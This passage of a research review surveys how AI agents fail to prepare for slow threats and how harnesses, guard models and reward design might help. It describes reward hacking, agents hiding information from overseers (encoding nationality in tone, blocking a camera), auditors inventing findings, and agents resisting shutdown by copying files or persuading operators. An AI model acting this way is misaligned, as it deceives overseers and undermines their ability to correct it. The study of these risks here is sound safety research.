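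Their comparison of two kinds of work suggests that alarms such as failing tests can make up for an agent's failure to notice a mistake, but that noticing a mistake is not enough to fix it. In software engineering, agents overlooked the first mistake in 76 per cent of cases but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks, apparently because they got little feedback on whether a fix had worked. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, and the researchers treat the contrast as provisional.

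### Separate plans for urgent and long-term work

An alarm can also distract an agent from its other work. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGA* that agents in a Civilization-style game spent too much on their armies and neglected buildings that pay off slowly, such as granaries and marketplaces. The researchers attribute this to planning everything in a single output, which lets one emergency disrupt the whole plan.

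The SAGA system divides decisions among six controllers, which handle technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units. If an army approaches, the planner can change its military orders without cancelling a city's order for a marketplace. Every six turns, the system reviews its progress and sets new goals with deadlines. A rule-based alarm triggers an immediate review when, for example, enemy troops appear within four tiles of a city.

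Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other methods, using the same language model and ten games of 150 turns for each. SAGA averaged 16.3 buildings and the next best method 7.5, and SAGA's lead over all five was statistically significant. Its average score was also higher, at 60.7 against 47.8 and 43.7 for its two strongest competitors, but those differences could be due to chance.

When the researchers removed the six-turn review, the number of buildings fell to 5.9 and the number of technologies fell from 13.4 to 5.9, but military strength did not fall. Regular reviews seem to protect slow projects. The effect of separate plans is less clear, because the researchers did not test SAGA with a single combined plan. In one of SAGA's worst games, cities kept producing unnecessary military units instead of marketplaces, and border cities never got walls and were lost.

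Giving the planner more text did not help either. When the researchers replaced short descriptions of each unit's surroundings with raw map data, the average score fell to 45.3. A harness that added every available fact to each turn's report might therefore make threats harder for an agent to recognise.

These results fit a general weakness at long tasks better than a specific neglect of threats, because the agents neglected peaceful projects and focused too much on visible enemies. There is also some evidence that agents fail to follow good advice. In a series of five games with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, a review after each game correctly identified excessive military spending and added advice for the next game, but the agent could not reliably follow it.

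SAGA's alarm responds to sudden events, and none of its six controllers is assigned to track a rival's slow progress towards victory. Its results therefore do not show whether separate planning would prevent the CivBench defeats.

### Giving agents a simulator

A simulator could help an agent that chooses the best-looking next step without working out where it leads. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. The simulator was a copy of the task, so its predictions were accurate. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes into place. The table shows six of the models.

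| Model | Used the simulator at least once | Success without it | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Access to the simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models, made no difference for one and raised it by 1 or 2 points for the other two. In a separate set of image questions, where the simulator generated video, GPT-5 never used it.

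When Qian and colleagues instructed agents to simulate every action before taking it, their success rate fell further. Agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. Runs with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, although agents may have made more calls on harder problems.

The low rates of use fit the view that agents do not check. But success fell when agents were forced to use the simulator, which suggests that they also struggled to use what they saw. This is the closest available test of a forced check, but it may underestimate how much one would help in CivBench. A victory report shows how close each rival is to winning, whereas an agent using a simulator has to choose what to try and then interpret the result. The tasks were also short, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

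### A separate model that forecasts harm

Another model can also do the forecasting. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard called VANGUARD that reads the run so far before each step, predicts what will happen and then judges whether the agent should continue. In one of their examples, an agent sets up graphics software that depends on a particular driver and later plans to update that driver for another project. The guard predicts that the update will break the earlier work and flags the update as unsafe.

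The training data consisted of 75,180 examples from simulated runs. The guard earned a reward for each forecast according to

(1 − λ) × similarity to what actually happened + λ × usefulness for the safety judgement.

Across four benchmarks, which included both deliberate attacks and agents' own mistakes, harmful outcomes occurred in 39.7 per cent of cases without a guard. The average was 7.1 per cent with VANGUARD and 23.0 per cent with six other defences. When Xiong and colleagues trained VANGUARD without forecasting, the average rate of harm on three of the benchmarks rose from 7.2 to 14.9 per cent.

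The choice of λ also affected how often the guard blocked legitimate work.

| λ | Harmful outcomes, three benchmarks | Harmless tasks completed, one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 39.2% |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.75 halved the rate of harm but stopped the agent from completing about a third of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have finished. If dangerous tasks were rare, 0.5 would usually be better.

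The guard could also give some early warning. On the same three benchmarks, about 43 per cent of cases ended in harm without a guard. The rate was 28.0 per cent when the guard was given only the first quarter of each run, and 17.5 per cent when it was given the first half.

VANGUARD used only information the agent already had, so its success suggests that many of these failures are better explained by agents not working out where an action will lead than by agents failing to look, although in many cases someone was deliberately trying to mislead them. VANGUARD prevents harm by stopping the agent, so against a slow threat it could only warn the agent, which would still have to respond.

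### Finding mistakes after they happen

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also introduces Scout, a model trained to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. The paper reports that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5 per cent of the runs that contained one. Leading models reading the finished runs were not much better at finding it. The best identified the exact step in only 26.8 per cent of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3 per cent of failed computer-use runs. Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters, was more accurate.

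The researchers then used Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs.

Choosing among finished attempts works only when the agent can safely make several. If one attempt deletes the only copy of an experiment, choosing a different attempt cannot bring it back. The researchers suggest that Scout could also flag mistakes during a run, but they have not tested this.

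Scout's results support the view that agents are generally weak at long tasks, because most of the mistakes it looks for have nothing to do with threats. Scout may also be poorly suited to slow threats. In about 43 per cent of the failed runs, the researchers found no single decisive mistake, because the failure had built up gradually. An agent can lose to a slow threat in the same way. Putting off a check for one more turn is rarely a clear mistake, so a model that looks for the first wrong step may flag nothing until it is too late to respond.

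## Training signals that might correct it, and the case against them

Training could change the model itself, unlike a reminder or an alarm, which an agent may ignore. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward. It made the beer-game agents of Long and colleagues more stable, and it helped the models of Schmied and colleagues act on what they knew in short tasks. Slow threats are harder to train for, because the reward comes long after the decision that led to it. Some safety researchers also argue against rewarding agents for planning far ahead.

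### Why the final result teaches prevention poorly

The simplest reward for a long task is its result, such as a win or a loss. But a game can take thousands of tool calls, and the result does not show which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GRPO, a common training method, runs the agent several times from the same start, compares each run's reward with the group average, and makes every action in an above-average run more likely. If the agent built walls at step 1,200 and sent a settler into an ambush at step 1,300, both decisions get the same credit.

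Many training methods also multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. The developer chooses this factor, which is separate from any preference the model expresses about money. The table shows how much weight a delayed outcome keeps.

| Discount factor | 20 steps away | 100 steps away | 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
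| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

In the earlier choice between a library worth 10 now and walls that avert an expected loss of 15 later, the walls are better only if the later benefit keeps more than two-thirds of its value after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the benefit can be at most 40 steps away. If each tool call counts as a step and each turn takes ten calls, that is only four turns.

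Setting the factor to 1 removes this problem, but a prevented loss still doesn't appear in the result. In the earlier example with a 30 per cent chance of a threat, preparing saves 40 if the threat is real and wastes 10 if it isn't. Preparing is therefore better by 5 on average but worse in seven games out of ten. Even if nothing else affected the reward, it would take about 820 runs with preparation and 820 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

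GRPO can even train agents not to prepare when preparing is worthwhile. Its standard form divides each run's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the runs in a group share a starting position, the threat is real in 30% of starting positions, and half the runs in each group prepare. Without a threat, the runs that prepare fall 5 below average and the standard deviation is 5, so they score −1. With a threat, they come out 20 above average and the standard deviation is 20, so they score +1. A gain of 40 therefore counts no more than a loss of 10. Preparing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes it rarer. Without the division, it would score 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = +2.5. Random variation from other sources would reduce this distortion, but it would also make the benefit of preparing harder to detect.

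Reward also cannot strengthen a habit that the agent never shows. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that a trait that goes along with high reward spreads during training only if some of the model's actions display it. If an agent checks on its rivals in 1 per cent of runs, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight runs will include a check. Developers might have to start the habit with reminders or examples before reward could reinforce it.

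### Rewards for intermediate positions

Rewarding the agent during the game, most obviously for its current score, would shorten the delay, but the score can be misleading. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games and counted how often the one with the higher score led to the worse outcome. They call such a pair a scoreboard trap. Traps made up 8 per cent of pairs in backgammon, 68 per cent in Othello and 26 per cent in Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. In Freeciv, the share fell from 55 per cent in the first tenth of the game, when an agent has the most time to prepare, to 8 per cent in the last.

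Liu and colleagues estimated the value of a Freeciv position by having the game's built-in players finish the game from there eight times and averaging the final scores. They used these values and the results of the agent's own games to train a judge, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, to predict which of two positions would turn out better. The judge compared each new position with four reference positions whose final scores were known, and the researchers used its preferences to estimate the new position's final score. The agent, Qwen3-8B, received a reward when its decisions raised that estimate.

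The judge chose correctly in 77.5 per cent of scoreboard traps it had not seen in training. Six models without this training, including GPT-6 Astra, chose correctly in only 26 to 34 per cent, although they reached about 80 per cent when the score was not misleading. Warning the larger models that scores can mislead raised their accuracy only to between 32 and 38 per cent. Liu and colleagues also trained two otherwise identical judges on the same pairs. The one that learned from replayed outcomes reached 61.0 per cent, and the one that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions reached 39.1 per cent. A developer who asks a strong model to grade an agent's foresight may therefore pass on the same weakness.

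Judging positions better did not clearly make the agent play better. Each training phase started earlier in the game than the last. The table shows the improvement in the phase that started with 80 turns left, then the final results over full games of 120 turns.

| Reward | Gain with 80 turns left | Final score, full game | Games ending in elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 7.4 | 30.0% |
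| Final score | 5.0 | 23.2 | 4.2% |
| Current score | 0.8 | 23.3 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 8.9 | 21.3 | 9.7% |
| Current score, then judge | – | 22.4 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then judge | – | 23.4 | 4.0% |

The judge helped most in the middle of the game, when traps were still common. Over the full game, however, the agent trained on the best mixed reward scored almost the same as those trained on the two simple rewards. The agent trained with the judge alone was eliminated more than twice as often as the one trained on the final score. An eliminated player scores zero, and these extra eliminations account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two agents' scores.

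Elimination is the outcome here that most resembles a loss to a neglected threat, and training with a reward based only on the final score reduced its rate from 30.0 to 4.2 per cent. An agent can learn a good deal about survival from final results, at least when games last 120 turns and training starts near their end. It may learn less from them in tasks that run for thousands of steps.

The way the judge works might explain the extra eliminations, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. The judge receives every player's score but only the agent's own gold, technologies, cities and units, so a rival's army could approach without changing the estimate much. The built-in players may also rescue a badly defended position during the replays, which would make it look safer than it would be with the agent playing.

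A third possibility is that the method passes too little credit back to early decisions. The discount factor is 1, but another setting, λ = 0.9, reduces the weight of later errors in the judge's estimates. If the agent is suddenly eliminated, the difference between the judge's last estimate and the actual result has only 12 per cent of its full weight for a decision 20 steps earlier, and 1.5 per cent for one 40 steps earlier. A threat that does not appear in the judge's estimates until the end would barely change how the agent learned to play beforehand.

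### Simulated consequences and aftermath training

Unlike a Freeciv game, a real city or hospital cannot be restarted from a saved position. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, instead simulate how a model's advice might spread through society over time, and use the projected consequences to align the model. They also wrote 100 scenarios in which an apparently harmless request could lead to indirect harm. For example, a plan to cut a hospital's costs might save money for a year but drive away nurses the hospital needs the year after.

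Their method improved results on the 100 scenarios by more than 20 per cent. On three existing safety benchmarks, its answers beat those of strong alternatives more than 70 per cent of the time on average. This suggests that models can learn to consider delayed harm when giving advice, but it does not show that an agent would keep checking for such harm over hundreds of steps. Foreseeing a consequence in an answer doesn't involve looking for new evidence or carrying out a response over a long period. The quality of the training signal also depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Replays in Freeciv use the game's real rules, but no one can rerun a society to check a forecast about it.

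Another proposal, from August 2026, is to train agents on the aftermath of their actions. A training run usually ends when software scores the task, so an agent that deletes a backup to free disk space may count as successful if the program it was writing works. The proposal would extend the example past that point. Someone might need the backup a week later, investigators might trace its loss to the agent, and the company might restrict the agent's access. The agent would have to predict these events and would earn reward for accuracy.

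The continuations would have to be realistic, including many in which little happens. If every shortcut led to disaster, an agent could get a perfect score by always forecasting disaster. Scoring forecasts is also better than rewarding expressions of concern, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. VANGUARD, the guard model described earlier, offers some indirect support, since training it to forecast made it better at preventing harm. But VANGUARD judges another agent's actions, while aftermath training would have to change what the agent itself does. An agent that already predicts the consequences but doesn't act on them might only get better at describing them.

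### Comparing runs with and without preparation

A more direct signal would measure what preparation achieved. This is a suggestion, not a tested method. The software would save the game when a threat first became detectable and continue it in two branches, one in which the agent prepares and one in which it doesn't. Both branches would use the same random events wherever possible. The reward for preparing would be

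average outcome with preparation − average outcome without it.

In the example, this difference is +40 when the threat is real and −10 when it isn't. It now includes each prevented loss, because the other branch shows what would have happened. Pairing the runs also removes much of the luck, so about 165 pairs, or 330 runs, would be enough to detect the average benefit of 5, compared with about 1,640 unpaired runs.

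The same method could reward an agent for checking on a rival. The agent would receive the result of the check in one branch but not in the other. If the result led to a better response, the check would earn credit, even though it changed nothing on the map. A check that found nothing would earn slightly less than zero because it used time and context. Over many games, the average would show how often checking is worthwhile.

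The measured value of preparing depends on what the agent in the unprepared branch does after the split. If it keeps checking and responds later, the comparison measures the benefit of preparing now instead of waiting. If it never checks again, preparation will look more valuable than it would be for a vigilant agent. Developers would also need many replays, which are practical in a game or a test copy of a computer system but often impossible in a live business.

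### How agents could game the rewards

Any of these signals could teach an agent to earn reward without handling threats better, which developers call reward hacking. A reward for mentioning threats would be the easiest to hack, since an agent could write "I must watch this rival" every turn without building an army or changing anything else it does.

Training on what a model writes could make its writing a poorer guide to what it does. For example, a model penalised for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning could stop mentioning them but take as many as before. A reward for foresight could have a similar effect, since a model could easily earn it by writing warnings without acting on them. Such a reward would also make the first delay measure proposed earlier unreliable, because that measure depends on when an agent mentions a threat.

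Penalising an agent only when a monitor catches it cheating may also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This prevented even some cheating that the monitors missed, but they tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

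An agent that earns reward for finding threats may invent them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, it learned to make up alarming ones and to pressure models into confessing. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and filled half of each training batch with harmless models, which they found necessary to keep false alarms low. The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and slightly beat the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality.

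Training against slow threats would likewise need many runs in which no threat arrives, and a cost for responding to nothing. If a justified response earns A and a needless one costs B, the agent does best by responding when the probability of a threat is above

B/(A + B).

With the earlier figures of 40 and 10, the threshold is 0.2, the same as the break-even probability for preparing. If needless responses carry no penalty, the threshold falls to zero, and the agent does best by preparing for everything. Each check needs a small penalty too, or the agent will check every turn.

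Rewarding an agent for each threat it defeats could also lead it to let a small threat grow, or provoke a rival, to collect the reward later. Rewarding changes in the value of the position discourages this, because the agent loses reward as the threat grows and removing the threat only makes up that loss. But this works only if the judge lowers its estimate of the position as the threat grows. If it does so only when the agent is about to defeat the threat, or if it overrates certain positions, the agent can learn to exploit the error.

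### The case for short-sighted agents

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that an agent learning from distant outcomes may discover a plan that earns high reward but that people would reject if they understood it. This is a more serious risk than needless walls. Each step of the plan can look harmless on its own, and people cannot penalise the plan unless they detect it, which gets harder as agents become more capable.

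Their remedy is to let the agent learn only from the reward for its next action. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise the reward now plus all expected later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours actions that maximise

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, but the agent need not be short-sighted. The overseer, which may be a person or a substitute model, approves an action if it looks useful for the rest of the task. The overseer could therefore approve a check on a rival immediately, whatever happened 50 turns later. The agent would still plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer could understand.

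Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three simplified tasks, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

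In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training led the model to hide clues about nationality in the tone of its rewrite, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

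In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to do this. When the researchers added errors to the approval signal, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to perform well, so short-sighted training works best when the overseer has good judgement.

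Another test by Farquhar and colleagues is directly relevant to the Freeciv rewards. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a simulated run, in which a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what later happens. Replays and the comparison of branches suggested above do base rewards on what later happens. This corrects a judge who misreads positions, but it can also reward a plan that nobody understands.

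The evidence for MONA is limited to three tasks that the researchers designed to tempt the agent, and the two with language models had only two steps each. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, and an agent may have learned to plan against its overseers from some other part of its training. MONA may also miss brilliant strategies. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts at the time, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and propose it mainly for much more capable ones.

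### When the threat is human correction

An operator's plan to shut down an agent can be a slow, foreseeable threat. It develops over days or weeks, the agent may be able to read about it in emails, and it becomes harder to prevent the longer the agent waits. If training rewards an agent for finding and removing obstacles to its task early, the agent may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. It could copy its files elsewhere or persuade the operator to postpone the decision. Better foresight would make these responses more effective, even if no one rewarded the agent for resisting people.

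Whether training would produce such an agent depends partly on why it learned to be vigilant. It might care about the user's project, or it might have learned to work out what earns reward. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that this second motive, reward-seeking, is different from reward hacking. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly because it expects a grader to catch any cheating. Tests with planted threats could not easily distinguish it from an agent that prepares because it cares about the project.

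Training on a wide range of threats could make this problem worse. Developers would want that variety so that the agent learned to watch for danger in general, not just to check one screen in one game. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The agent could therefore learn to work out what the grader rewards, which helps in every game, instead of learning to check a rival's score, which helps in only one.

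The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in one training run more often followed their grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment trained agents to handle slow threats. General vigilance might also work across tasks, and varied training would then favour it too.

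According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants high reward only in the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. That limits how far ahead it has reason to plan. But an agent can learn from the loss a threat causes only if the episode is long enough to include that loss. Training against slower threats therefore requires longer episodes, which could extend the period over which a reward-seeker schemes.

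### Limiting foresight to the task

One reply is that an agent can plan far ahead for its task without planning for its own future. The reward would count losses to the user, such as a full disk or a bankrupt company, but not the agent's own shutdown or replacement. Leaving these events out may not be enough, because a shutdown also stops the agent from earning the rest of its reward. Training would need to include cases where an operator plans to stop or redirect the agent, and penalise resistance even when it would help finish the task. An agent might still learn to recognise these cases as tests, so developers would also have to vary them and check its behaviour in other situations.

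People could also approve the agent's plans. This approach suits slow, foreseeable threats well, because people can predict them from the available information. An overseer without AlphaGo's insight can still see why an agent should check its disk space or keep a cash reserve. MONA gives up only the strategies that people cannot understand in advance, and few of the defeats described so far seem to have required such a strategy to prevent them.

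Farquhar and colleagues think the overseer should often predict how useful an action will be, without seeing what the agent does next. Requiring overseers to work out the whole plan themselves would be safer but rule out many good actions. For training runs of thousands of steps, people could judge a sample of actions and train a model to imitate their approval. That model might reward plans that merely sound cautious, so people would need to keep checking its ratings against their own.

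If a person in live use takes *a* turns to approve a countermeasure, only checks in the first *w* − *r* − *a* turns of the warning window are useful. With a window of 20 turns, a response time of 10 and an approval time of 5, the agent must check every 5 turns instead of every 10. Approving some responses in advance would avoid the delay. An operator could, for example, allow an agent to delete temporary files whenever a disk is 80 per cent full, but require it to ask before deleting anything else.

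As a compromise, developers could let the agent learn from outcomes a limited number of steps ahead and rely on approval for anything later. To learn from the loss itself, the agent would need a span at least as long as the delay between preparing and the loss, but the span wouldn't have to cover the whole task. In the grid experiment, a longer span generally improved performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. The safest span would therefore depend on both how slowly the threat develops and how much harm the agent could do within that span.
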